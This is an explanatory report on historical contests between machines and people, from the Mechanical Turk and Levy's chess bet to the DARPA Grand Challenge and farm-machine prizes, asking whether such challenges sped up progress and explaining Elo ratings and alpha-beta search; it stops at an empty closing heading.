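# Machines built to challenge human performance, and what makes them improve

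## How machines are scored against people

Machine challenges are public, scored tests that compare machines with people or with some human standard. The best known are chess matches between computers and grandmasters, but engineers have also set machines against people at arithmetic, programming, mathematics and sport, and the practice goes back to the eighteenth century. After several of the famous challenges, the machines got much better in a short time. It is harder than these cases suggest to establish whether machines regularly improve after a challenge, and what drives the improvement when they do.

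This report counts a challenge as having spurred improvement only if it was issued on a known date and machines have scores from before and after that date on the same scale. Those scores must then rise quickly, and faster than they were rising before. Any threshold for "quickly" is somewhat arbitrary, but about ten years to get from the level of an ordinary competitor to that of the best people seems reasonable. A machine's eventual win is not enough on its own. Flat scores count as a no, and so does a rise that continues at its old pace, because the challenge then only drew public attention to progress that was already happening.

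Machines may improve quickly after a challenge even if the challenge didn't help, because people tend to issue challenges when machines already look close to matching human performance. Contests that led nowhere also leave fewer records, so the slow and half-forgotten cases deserve as much weight as the famous ones.

### Matches and benchmarks

In a match, a machine and a person compete directly under agreed rules, as when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which any number of systems can attempt separately, as often as their builders like. Matches are easy to understand, but champions are busy and expensive, so matches are short and rare. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, but a score of, say, 70% means little until someone finds out how people do on the same tasks.

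A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on a benchmark under stated conditions. In an early example from chess, in the late 1970s, Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec put together twenty-four positions, half testing tactics and half testing strategy, mostly the handling of pawns. They gave the test to people in six bands of playing strength. Scores ranged from two correct answers to twenty-one and rose with playing strength, as the computer scientist Regan recounts in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Anyone could then place a program among human players without arranging a game, though only roughly, because the samples were small. Modern programs solve the tactical half instantly, so those twelve positions no longer separate one strong program from another, which is usually called saturation.

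Bratko and Kopec's six bands covered much of the human range, the span of performance from a beginner to the best person. A machine reaches parity when it performs as well as the best people. If a human baseline came from students or hurried volunteers, a machine can beat it and still be far from parity.

### The Elo rating

Chess has an unusually good ruler for its human range. The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo designed for American chess players, gives each player a number, and only the difference between two numbers has any meaning. If one player stands x points above another, the higher-rated player should take a share p of the points between them, where

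p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

and a win earns one point and a draw half a point.

With equal ratings, x is 0 and p is one half. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so p = 1/1.316, or 76%. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so p = 1/1.1, or 91%. Each further 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. p is a share of the points, not a chance of winning, so 76 points from 100 games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The formula also slightly overestimates the stronger player's score. According to Regan, players with a 200-point advantage score just under 75%, because the ratings are uncertain.

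Players informally call anyone rated above 2200 on the World Chess Federation's scale a master, and the federation requires a rating of 2500 for the grandmaster title. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in May 2014. Today's programs are rated far above 3000. Under the rating formula, a club player rated 1600 can expect to score about one point per thousand games against a champion rated 2800. A machine can therefore improve for years within the human range while still losing every game to the champion, and anyone who watched only the championship matches would see no progress and then a sudden win.

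Games between two programs show which one is stronger, but they do not place either on the human scale. That requires games against people, and programs get to play few of those.

### How much six games can show

The formula also works backwards, from a score to a rating gap. A result of 3.5 to 2.5 is 58% of the points, which corresponds to an advantage of about 58 rating points. If one of the winner's victories had been a draw, the match would have ended 3–3 and the estimated advantage would be zero. If one of the draws had been a win for the same player, the estimate would be about 120. A single mistake may therefore shift the estimate by about 60 rating points.

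Suppose one player is 50 points stronger and every game produces a winner. The stronger player then wins a six-game match 49% of the time, ties it 29% of the time and loses it 22% of the time. With a gap of 200 points, the figures are 85%, 12% and 3%. A six-game match is therefore usually long enough to reveal a large difference in strength but too short to reliably show a small one. A 50-point edge takes roughly 100 to 200 games to stand out from chance by the customary two standard deviations, depending on how many games are drawn.

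No machine has played many serious games against top human players. Regan estimates that there were only a few hundred notable human–computer games under tournament conditions in forty years, with at most a dozen for any major version of one machine. The United States Chess Federation labels a rating "provisional" if it rests on 25 games or fewer.

Grading the moves instead of the results gets more information from a short match. Regan had a strong chess program judge each move and converted the quality of play into a rating. For the 1997 match, the ratings were 2850 ± 190 for Deep Blue and 2585 ± 260 for Kasparov. If the two errors are independent, the 265-point gap has an uncertainty of about 320 points. The match was therefore good evidence that Deep Blue was near the champion's level, but it gave little indication of which of the two was stronger.

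Very unequal contests give a poor measure of the gap between the two sides. At a gap of 400 rating points, the weaker side can expect about half a point from six games, and at 800 about a twentieth of a point, so a 6–0 result hardly distinguishes one gap from the other. A handicap, an advantage given to the weaker side, brings the expected score closer to even, so each game provides more information. If the handicapped contest ends level, the size of the handicap measures the gap.

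### What three early machines show about a fair test

In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled a fake chess-playing machine, a life-size figure in Turkish dress seated behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. The Turk, as people called it, played human opponents for more than eighty years and usually won, until a fire destroyed it in 1854. Ashworth explains in *Scientist of the Day* that a strong chess player sat inside on a sliding seat and moved out of view as the exhibitor opened one door after another.

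In 1821, a spectator named Willis worked out a good deal about the automaton chess player from its exhibition alone. In *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player of Mr. De Kempelen*, he pointed out that the exhibitor always opened the doors in the same order and showed the machinery only at rest. The winding was the best clue. Clockwork needs winding in proportion to the work it does, yet the figure sometimes made sixty-three moves on one winding, while at other times the exhibitor wound it again after seven moves, or three, or once after none. The key seemed to turn the same number of times on each occasion. Willis then measured where a person could hide, and estimated that nearly half the chest was out of sight when the audience believed it had seen everything.

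Willis correctly concluded that a hidden person was playing, but he got some details wrong. He thought the player watched the board through the figure's waistcoat, when in fact magnets under the board showed where the pieces went. His argument was also bad. He held that no mechanism could vary its actions to suit the changing circumstances of a game, which was "the province of intellect alone".

An old account quoted in *The Turk at Odds* says that around 1820 the Turk gave every opponent "pawn and move", starting a pawn short and letting the opponent move first. The man hidden inside was then Jacques Mouret, one of the best players in France. Of fifty recorded games from this period, the Turk won forty-five, drew two and lost three. By Elo's formula, 46 points out of 50 puts it more than 400 points above its opponents even with the handicap, if the recorded games are typical. But that rating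 measures Mouret's play. The Turk's strength would have changed over the decades with whoever was in the box, so a score can only track a machine's progress if someone has checked what is producing the moves.

Willis's argument about intellect lasted about ninety years, until the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built El Ajedrecista ("the chess player") around 1912. This electromechanical device actually responded to an opponent's free choices. Torres Quevedo showed it at the Sorbonne in Paris in 1914, as the historian of technology Herbert Bruderer writes in Communications of the ACM. It played only one endgame, with a white king and rook against a lone black king.

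Chessprogramming wiki's *El Ajedrecista* sets out its method, after a French article of 1914. The three files at the left edge of the board form one zone and the three at the right edge another. After each move of the black king, the machine carried out the first of these rules that applied:

1. If the black king is in the same zone as the rook, the rook moves away sideways.
2. If the rook is more than one rank from the black king, the rook moves down one square.
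3. If the two kings are more than two ranks apart, the white king moves down one square.
4. If the kings are an odd number of files apart, the rook moves one square sideways.
5. If they are an even number of files apart, the white king steps towards the black king.
6. If they are on the same file, the rook moves down one square and gives check.

The machine played using only those six rules, wired up in relays. If the opponent made an illegal move, a light came on, and after the third illegal move the machine stopped playing.

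Torres Quevedo Museum's *The Chess Player* calls the machine unbeatable and lists among its victims the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the grandmaster Savielly Tartakower. Both claims are less impressive than they sound, since a bare king cannot win whoever moves it. There is also a catch in the rules. The museum gives 63 moves as the longest win for the second model, built in 1920, and tournament rules let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Under those rules a stubborn opponent might sometimes have escaped. (The wiki credits the first model with a win in under fifty moves from its fixed starting squares.)

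El Ajedrecista was a genuine automaton with a perfect record, but that record cannot place it on the scale of human skill. Elo's formula gives no finite answer when one side takes every point. A beginner and a grandmaster would both have lost, so the results could not show how the two differed in skill or how the machine compared with either. A better machine could not have won more often, so the results could not have shown improvement either. The museum concedes that the second model looked better but was no real advance on the first as an automaton. A fair test has to cover the skill that people will assume it measures, and both sides must be able to fail.

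By 1946 the machines were genuine and the task was ordinary office arithmetic, but the result still depended on what the organisers chose to score. That November the American army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* sponsored a contest in Tokyo between an abacus and an electric calculating machine. Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion operator from the savings bureau of the postal ministry, used the abacus, and Private Thomas Wood, who had won a contest to find the most expert calculator operator in Japan, used the machine. The abacus won by four points to one (Kojima, *The Japanese Abacus*, 1954).

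| Problems | Heats won, abacus–calculator | Point to |
|---|---|---|
| Addition: 50 numbers of 3 to 6 digits | 2–0 | Abacus |
| Subtraction: 5 problems, numbers of 6 to 8 digits | 2–0, one undecided | Abacus |
| Multiplication: 5 problems of 5 to 12 digits in all | 1–2 | Calculator |
| Division: 5 problems of 5 to 12 digits in all | 2–1 | Abacus |
| Mixed: all four operations | 1–0 | Abacus |

The margins varied widely. In the first addition heat, Matsuzaki took about 75 seconds and Wood took 120. In the second multiplication heat, both men got everything right and finished a second apart. The table lists Wood as the winner of the first multiplication heat, even though each man had four correct answers and Matsuzaki was 37 seconds faster. If that verdict is a misprint, the abacus won multiplication too, and the contest 5–0.

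The pattern probably arises because both contestants were people with tools. Addition consists almost entirely of entering the numbers, which Wood had to do by hand, so the motor could do little to speed him up. In multiplication the machine did more for each key he pressed. The abacus committee of the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which Kojima quotes, found much the same. It rated a first-grade abacus operator twice as fast as the calculator at addition and subtraction, whatever the length of the numbers. In multiplication and division the abacus kept some advantage up to about ten digits in total, the two were level from ten to twelve, and the calculator pulled further ahead with every digit after that. The committee's concession on long numbers is easier to believe because it judged the licensing examinations for abacus operators and was hardly neutral.

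The organisers had set multiplication problems of 5 to 12 digits, the range in which the committee judged the abacus at least as good as the calculator. If they had set fifteen-digit problems and left out addition and subtraction, the calculator would probably have won, even with the same two men and the same equipment.

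## Predictions, bets, prizes and tournaments

In some challenges, somebody commits to a prediction that machines will do a certain thing by a certain date, or to paying whoever builds a machine that does it. Such commitments could speed up progress in several ways. People who had never worked on the problem may hear of it and enter. A fixed date forces entrants to finish a whole working machine, when they might otherwise have spent years improving one part. If the machine fails, it fails in public, and its builders find out what broke. When several machines attempt the same task under the same rules, everyone can see which methods did best and copy them. A prediction alone does little more than set a date, while a yearly tournament can do all of this.

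### A forecast and a sceptic

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, another pioneer of artificial intelligence. He predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and that a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would also take the form of computer programs by then, he said. The lecture appeared in a journal early in 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. Simon admitted that the examples behind his optimism were "still very few". They included a program that found proofs of theorems, one that played decent draughts and several that played chess at a basic level.

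The chess prediction took forty years to come true. Simon had set a date, but his forecast came with no prize and no test, and for most of the decade chess programs hardly improved. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", and reported that Simon and Newell's own program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. He argued that computers could look far enough ahead to play draughts well, but that in chess the possible continuations multiply too fast, and people sense which parts of a position matter before they calculate. He did not believe a digital computer could do that, and he expected no significant advance until someone built an entirely different kind of machine.

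Two years later Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Papert arranged the game and describes it in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). A newsletter then reprinted the game alongside the remark about amateur chess. Dreyfus complained that he had stated a fact about the programs of the time and had predicted nothing. He was right about that, but his wider argument had a problem. If Mac Hack counted as a significant advance, Papert pointed out, then the limit that Dreyfus had called near lay beyond it. If Mac Hack did not count because it could not beat the champion, Dreyfus was only saying that machines were not yet superhuman. Papert also thought it pointless to ask for a yes or no answer on whether computers can play chess, since some of them plainly play it to some degree.

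Mac Hack's official American rating was 1523, and its best tournament performance was 1820, according to the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer's history on ChessBase. So when Simon's ten years ran out, the best program played at roughly club level. Papert's memo also implies that a strong program was already in development when Dreyfus made his remark, so the provocation probably had little to do with its development.

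### Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy in a casual game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy told him that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy had easily beaten a program a few weeks before and thought the prediction was nonsense, so he offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary.

Accounts differ on whom Levy bet against. The Computer History Museum's short biography, *David Levy*, names only McCarthy, but Levy lists four opponents in the museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Donald Michie, the professor giving the party, took half of McCarthy's side at once. Papert joined for £250 about a year later. He wanted to bet on five years instead of ten, but Levy declined because he thought that would be unfair to Papert. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had co-written a chess program called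 COKO, joined for another £250 in the early 1970s, and around 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, bringing the total to £1,250. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) also gives a first stake of £500 split between McCarthy and Michie. It values that stake at $1,250, which is easy to confuse with the final total in pounds.

Michie raised his stake because he planned to take up chess programming, and he added a side bet that he would have helped to develop the winning program. This is the best sign that the bet drew anyone to computer chess. But Levy's eventual opponent was Chess 4.7, written by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, neither of whom had bet.

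They played in Toronto in August 1978, as the ten years were ending. Levy chose moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program to calculate. He overdid it in the first game and barely drew, then won the next two. In the fourth he tried a sharp tactical opening to see what would happen, and lost. He returned to his slow plans, won the fifth and took the match by 3.5 to 1.5. Under Elo's formula, scoring 70% of the points corresponds to an advantage of about 147 rating points. Levy thought the real gap was at least 200, because he had taken an unnecessary risk in the game he lost. McCarthy paid cheerfully, but Kozdrowicki never paid. McCarthy wrote that he had expected an intelligent program to win and was sorry that the progress had come from brute-force search.

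Levy then bet $1,000 on another five years, and in 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, the reigning computer champion, by four games to nil. His score had improved since 1978 even though programs had become stronger. He had trained with Danny Kopec, co-author of the twenty-four-position test, on a "do-nothing" strategy of making quiet moves and waiting for the program to weaken its own position. Machines can therefore do worse against one well-prepared specialist even as they improve in general.

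After that match, Levy and the magazine *Omni* offered $5,000 to the first team to beat him. Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat him four games to nil in 1989, eleven years later than McCarthy had forecast.

### Tournaments and the Fredkin Prize

By then chess programs had been playing one another every year for two decades. In 1970 Tony Marsland, a researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories, suggested a chess demonstration for the annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intending computers to play against people. The organiser Monroe Newborn preferred a tournament for computers only, and six programs met over three rounds in New York. Chess 3.0, the forerunner of Levy's opponent, won all its games. Marsland's program collapsed within a few moves because of programming errors, prompting a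 mocking headline about the event in the *New York Times*. The tournament became annual and ran until 1994.

Levy, who began commentating on these tournaments in 1971, considered them the main reason programs improved steadily. The programmers chatted during and between games, and went home knowing how everyone else did things. Newborn (2020), in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess*, calls the events "terrific catalysts for progress". On ChessBase he gives the example of iterative deepening, in which a program searches to a shallow depth, then repeats the search one step deeper each time. By his account, this took programs from good club level almost to master level within a year or two.

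Both men helped run the tournaments and had reason to think well of them. Northwestern's programs also dominated for about ten years, which is a little surprising if ideas spread so freely, though its team may have kept having new ones. Greenblatt did not enter Mac Hack in 1970, partly because he was busy. He also thought it better for the field if programs entered local human tournaments whenever they were ready, instead of playing four or five games once a year.

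Remote play revived the old worry that a person might secretly be choosing the machine's moves. The Soviet program Kaissa, which won the first world computer championship in Stockholm in 1974, played by telephone from Moscow. One of the other programmers asked how anyone would know there was no grandmaster in the room, so Levy arranged for an employee of the British firm that had made the Soviet team's computer to sit beside it during the games.

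In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a prize for computer chess, as Peterson (1997) reports. Chessprogramming wiki gives its three stages:

- $5,000 for the first machine to reach master level, which went to Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories for Belle;
- $10,000 for the first at international master level, which went to Deep Thought's builders in 1989;
- $100,000 for the first to beat a world champion, which Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* says three of Deep Blue's builders shared in 1997.

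The smaller stages rewarded progress within the human range while programs still could not beat the champion. Deep Thought also tied for second in the Fredkin Masters Open in May 1988, in a field with more than twenty masters, according to *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*. Events like that gave programs some of the games against strong human players that they otherwise lacked. The money probably mattered less, at least at the end. Computer History Museum's *Endgame* attributes IBM's interest to the recognition it would gain by defeating the champion, and a third of $100,000 was a small reward for years of work on a specialised computer.

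Did any of this make programs improve faster? *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) begins each chapter with a rating for the programs of the period it covers. The table below shows the yearly gains, assuming each rating is the level programs had reached by the end of the period. The last row combines two chapters.

| Period | Rating | Points gained per year | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
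| 1957–69 | 1600 | – | Simon's forecast, Levy's bet |
| 1970–78 | 2000 | 44 | ACM tournaments |
| 1979–83 | 2200 | 40 | Fredkin Prize |
| 1984–89 | 2500 | 50 | *Omni* prize |
| 1990–97 | 2750 | 31 | – |

The ratings are round numbers, so small differences mean nothing, but they show no jump after Fredkin offered his prize in 1980. The effect of the tournaments is harder to judge. Schaeffer's article puts programs at about 1400 in 1970, which would raise the gain for 1970–78 to 67 points a year and make the early tournaments look more effective. Programs may also have kept up a steady pace only because the tournaments continued. Computers were getting faster throughout, which would have raised the ratings anyway.

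### The DARPA Grand Challenge

Driverless vehicles are a much clearer before-and-after example. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. It received 106 applications and picked fifteen vehicles for the race on 13 March 2004, but two withdrew before the start.

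DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists what happened to the other thirteen vehicles. The best, from Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, covered 7.4 miles before it veered off a mountain switchback and got stuck on a bank of earth. A rock the size of a football stopped another. One flipped over at its first right-angle turn, and four never left the starting area. The median distance was three-quarters of a mile.

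DARPA announced a second race the next day (DARPA, 2014) and later doubled the prize. On 8 October 2005, 23 vehicles set off on a 132-mile course in Nevada, and five finished. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours 53 minutes. Three others beat the ten-hour limit, and the fifth took nearly thirteen hours. The median distance was now 26 miles. Eleven teams ran in both races, and all of them got further the second time (DARPA, 2006).

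| Team (best vehicle) | Miles in 2004 | Miles in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Red Team | 7.4 | 132 |
| SciAutonics | 6.7 | 16 |
| Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 | 26 |
| Golem Group | 5.2 | 22 |
| Caltech | 1.3 | 8 |
| TerraMax | 1.2 | 132 |
| CIMAR | 0.45 | 14 |
| ENSCO | 0.2 | 81 |
| Virginia Tech | 0 | 44 |
| Axion Racing | 0 | 66 |
| CajunBot | 0 | 17 |

Returning teams improved a great deal in nineteen months. Newcomers also mattered, as applications rose to 195 and 160 of them came from new teams, including Stanford's. DARPA published every team's technical paper, and teams compared notes in the garages during the eight-day qualifying event. The race thus had all the conditions that could make a public commitment work.

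The distances exaggerate the improvement, though. The 2004 course reached a steep mountain road within the first seven miles, while the 2005 course began on a dry lake bed and had its narrowest, steepest pass at the end. The qualifying rounds show a smaller improvement. In 2004, 8 of 21 teams completed a test course of about 1.4 miles, and in 2005, 23 of 43 finished a 2.5-mile course at least once. Even so, five vehicles in the 2005 race got over that last pass after more than a hundred miles of desert, which no vehicle in the first race came close to doing.

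No earlier races exist to compare with the 2004 race, so the results cannot show how fast vehicles were improving before it. DARPA's survey of the field found a few research groups, which had prototypes that often moved very slowly and were relying on future computers to speed them up. The agency doubted that much would have happened without the race or a large new investment. That may well be right, but DARPA organised the race and was assessing its own event.

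### Prizes for farm machines

The best statistical evidence on prizes comes from English agriculture. The Royal Agricultural Society of England gave money and medals for new farm machines at its annual shows, and its judges tested the entries in trials. In 1856, for example, it offered £500 for a steam cultivator that could economically replace the plough or the spade, and compared the entries with horse ploughing on time and labour. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 and matched them with British patents.

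The society published its list of prizes a year before each show. The economists sorted the machines into twelve categories and asked whether a category attracted more entries when it had larger prizes. In simplified form, their model is

expected entries = exp(a × log(prize money) + b × medals + category effect + year effect + category trends)

The category effect accounts for kinds of machine that always attracted more inventors, and the year effect accounts for years that were good or bad across all categories. The trends let each category grow or decline at its own pace. The estimates therefore come from comparing each category with itself in years when it had smaller prizes, after allowing for what happened in the other categories in the same years. Because prize money enters as a logarithm, doubling it multiplies expected entries by 2 to the power a. One more medal multiplies them by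 e to the power b.

Over the century, doubling the prize money drew about 7% more entries, and each extra medal drew 12% more. A gold medal drew 53% more, but this estimate shrank and became statistically uncertain once the model also accounted for prize money, because the society tended to offer the two together. Inventors cared about medals for practical reasons. A typical cash prize was only about a third of the price of a single machine, but winners could advertise the society's approval.

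Prizes can attract more entries without leading to more inventions, and over the whole century they had no detectable effect on patents. They did have an effect between 1856 and 1872. The society had decided in 1855 to rotate its prizes through three groups of machines, one group a year, so it could not favour whichever field was making rapid progress. In those years a gold medal increased patents in its category by 12–16%, while doubling the prize money increased them by less than 1%. The gold medal's effect was 23% for patents valuable enough that their owners later paid a £50 renewal fee, though this estimate also weakened once the model included prize money. Inventors did not seem to be switching from other categories to follow the prizes. Even those who never entered the shows patented more when the society offered a gold medal in their field.

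These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The society announced only sixteen gold medals in the period covered. Some inventors may have patented ideas they already had, because they were about to show them in public. Inventors also knew from the rotation, years ahead, when their turn would come, so they could hold an invention back until then. Every group had its turn within three years, which makes it very hard to tell extra inventions from delayed ones.

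*Prestige and Profit* (Khan, 2017), a study of an older English society, is less favourable to prizes. It examines several thousand awards made by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, again matched with patents. Inventors whose work was valuable in the marketplace usually patented it and ignored the prizes. The difference may be partly because the Royal Society of Arts at first refused prizes to patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society let inventors have both. A prize seems likely to attract better work if entrants don't have to give up something more valuable to compete for it.

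Modern prizes can also attract far more spending than they pay out. Brunt and colleagues note that 26 teams together spent over $100 million competing for the $10 million X-Prize for suborbital spaceflight. However, some of those teams might have spent the money on spaceflight anyway.

### Separating a prize from a trend

Sponsors want their prizes to be won, so they are especially likely to choose problems that were already close to being solved. The Fredkin Prize is open to this objection because its stages were the next levels on a scale on which programs were already improving.

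The objection that prizes are offered for problems already close to being solved has less force against the DARPA Grand Challenge. DARPA chose driverless vehicles partly because Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and few people who watched the 2004 race would have thought the problem nearly solved. But some of the failures that day were mundane: one vehicle's brakes locked, and another stopped on a hill because it didn't have enough throttle. Faults like these can hide how good the rest of a machine is, so the technology may have been closer to ready than the longest run of 7.4 miles suggests.

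Separating the effect of a prize from an existing trend requires both earlier scores and similar problems that got no prize. A sponsor could ask experts for twenty problems that seem about equally close to solution and test machines on all of them for a few years. It would then draw lots to choose ten for prizes and continue the same tests on all twenty. Drawing lots would prevent the sponsor from choosing easier problems for the prizes, which could otherwise explain faster improvement on those ten. If progress on the other ten slowed, the prizes might only have moved researchers from one problem to another. Testing would also have to continue well past the deadline, in case the prizes only sped up work that researchers would have done anyway. The agricultural society's rotation came closest to such an experiment, but it left no group of machines permanently without a prize.

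## Search and faster computers in chess and draughts

Chess programs gained rating points at about the same rate whether or not anyone had just offered a prize, most likely because nearly all of them chose moves by searching through possible continuations, a method that works better on a faster computer. Programmers could expect some improvement from each new machine, and they gained more by making the search more efficient.

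### How a chess program chooses a move

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described the method before there was a working program to test it. A computer cannot calculate every line of play to the end of the game. A player usually has about thirty legal moves, so one move by each side can lead to about a thousand positions, and forty moves by each side to 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need about 10^106 years to choose its first move.

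Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and then estimating which side stood better. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. His example, slightly condensed, was

score = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5W + 0.1M

Each letter is White's number minus Black's: K for kings, Q for queens, R for rooks, B for bishops, N for knights, P for pawns, W for weak pawns and M for legal moves. If White is a knight ahead but has two more weak pawns and five fewer legal moves than Black, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so White's advantage is worth about a pawn and a half. The 200 for the king makes checkmate outweigh everything else.

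The program then needs a rule for choosing between moves, and Shannon's rule was minimax. White wants a high score and Black a low one. Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine positions that can result:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +4 | −7 |
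| C | +5, −6, +8 | −6 |

Black will pick the lowest number in each row, so White should pick the row whose lowest number is highest. That is row A, even though the highest number, +8, is in row C. To look further ahead, the program scores the position at the end of each line of play and works backwards, taking the lowest score where Black moves and the highest where White moves.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. The program scores all three replies to A and finds that White can count on +1. The first reply to B scores −7. B is now certain to be worse than A, whatever the other two replies lead to, so the program skips them. The first reply to C scores +5, which settles nothing, but the second scores −6, and the program skips the third. It has scored six positions instead of nine and still plays A. (Alpha and beta are the scores that the two sides are already sure of.)

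The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves and replies. If it had tried the −6 reply to C first, it would have needed to examine only five positions. If it had taken White's moves in the order B, C, A, it would have needed to examine all nine, because each move would have been better than the one before.

Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, explains why the saving is so large in a deep search. To reject a bad move, the program needs only one reply that refutes it. It does have to check all of its own answers to that reply, to be sure that the refutation works. So in most of the tree, levels where the program tries every move alternate with levels where it tries just one. Suppose there are b moves in every position and the program looks d plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one side and d is even. Minimax scores b^d positions.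 Alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores 2b^(d/2) − 1. With 36 moves in each position, the numbers are:

| Depth in plies | Minimax | Alpha-beta, perfect order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,296 | 71 |
| 4 | 1.7 million | 2,591 |
| 8 | 2.8 trillion | 3.4 million |

A program that scores 3.4 million positions in the time allowed can search eight plies ahead with alpha-beta, but barely more than four without it. Alpha-beta doubles the depth by halving the exponent, so each further ply multiplies the work by about 6, the square root of 36, instead of by 36.

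Programs can get quite close to the perfect order in which to try moves, though none knows it in advance. Iterative deepening helps because each shallow search shows which moves to try first in the next one. Programs also give priority to moves that have just refuted similar moves, and they store the scores of positions they have already seen, since different move orders often lead to the same position.

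A search that stops at a fixed depth may stop halfway through an exchange. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, the formula puts White nine points ahead. Shannon therefore wanted to score only quiet positions, and later programs follow captures beyond the normal depth until one side has none worth making. In an early measurement that Hsu quotes, a program with this extension played as well as one that searched four plies deeper without it. The extension required searching two to four times as many positions, while four more plies could have required a thousand times as many. Slow plans like David Levy's remained a problem.

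Shannon thought that a program which examined every move to a fixed depth would be slow and weak. He preferred a selective search closer to human practice, and cited an experiment in which a chess master considered just 44 positions before choosing a move. Early programs did discard moves that looked unpromising, but they sometimes discarded the best one. In a book review, John McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, says that programmers gave up this kind of pruning in about 1969 and that their programs got better. The team at Northwestern University led the change. After its program won the early computer championships, its rivals almost completely abandoned selective search, according to the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*

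### What one more ply is worth

If all programs search in much the same way, their strength should depend heavily on how deep they search. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon tested this with Belle, which later won them the first Fredkin Prize. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Belle searched 200 positions a second as software alone and about 160,000 with special circuits they built for it. Each extra ply takes six times as much work, so that 800-fold increase allows between three and four more plies. The whole machine cost $17,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

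Thompson had Belle play against itself, with one copy searching one ply deeper than the other. Several other programmers repeated the experiment, and Ernst Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected their results:

| Year | Program | Depths tested | Games per match | Elo points per extra ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3–8 | 20 | 246 |
| 1983 | Belle | 4–9 | 20 | 217 |
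| 1990 | Hitech | 4–9 | 16 | 195 |
| 1990 | Lotech | 4–9 | 16 | 232 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 3–9 | 20 | 228 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3–9 | 80 | 200 |

(Lotech was Hitech with some of its chess knowledge removed. The Turk was an honest program named after the fake automaton.)

The averages agree surprisingly well, at about 200 points or a little more. But these experiments could not show whether the tenth ply is worth as much as the fourth, because the individual matches were too short. If the deeper copy scored 15 out of 20, for example, its estimated advantage would be 191 points, with a 95% range of about 40 to 480. The same percentage over 1,000 games would narrow the range to about 165–215.

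Heinz judged that each match needed at least 1,000 games, and had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at depths from 5 to 12 plies. As both copies searched deeper, the deeper one won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses hardly changed. So extra plies bring diminishing returns, at least for Fritz. Haworth later recalculated the figures and found the evidence stronger than Heinz had claimed. Guid and Bratko compared three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the size of the effect depends on the position and on how good the evaluation function is.

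The results can also be expressed as rating points gained per doubling of computer speed. Searching an extra ply that takes six times the work requires about 2.6 doublings, so Belle's gains come to 84–95 points per doubling. The program Zugzwang, which its programmer tested directly at different speeds, gained 109 points per doubling. Each doubling adds a roughly constant number of points, so a steady rise in rating needs exponential growth in speed, which the computer industry was supplying. If speed doubles every two years and each doubling adds 90 points, ratings rise by 45 points a year, close to the rate at which chess programs improved in the 1970s and 1980s.

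That match is partly luck. Games between two copies of a program probably exaggerate the value of depth, because the deeper copy finds everything the other one finds and a bit more. Between Belle and the Deep Blue of 1997, speed rose 1,250-fold, or just over ten doublings, while the best rating rose from about 2200 to 2750. That is only 53 points per doubling, even including improvements in software.

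### From Deep Thought to Deep Blue

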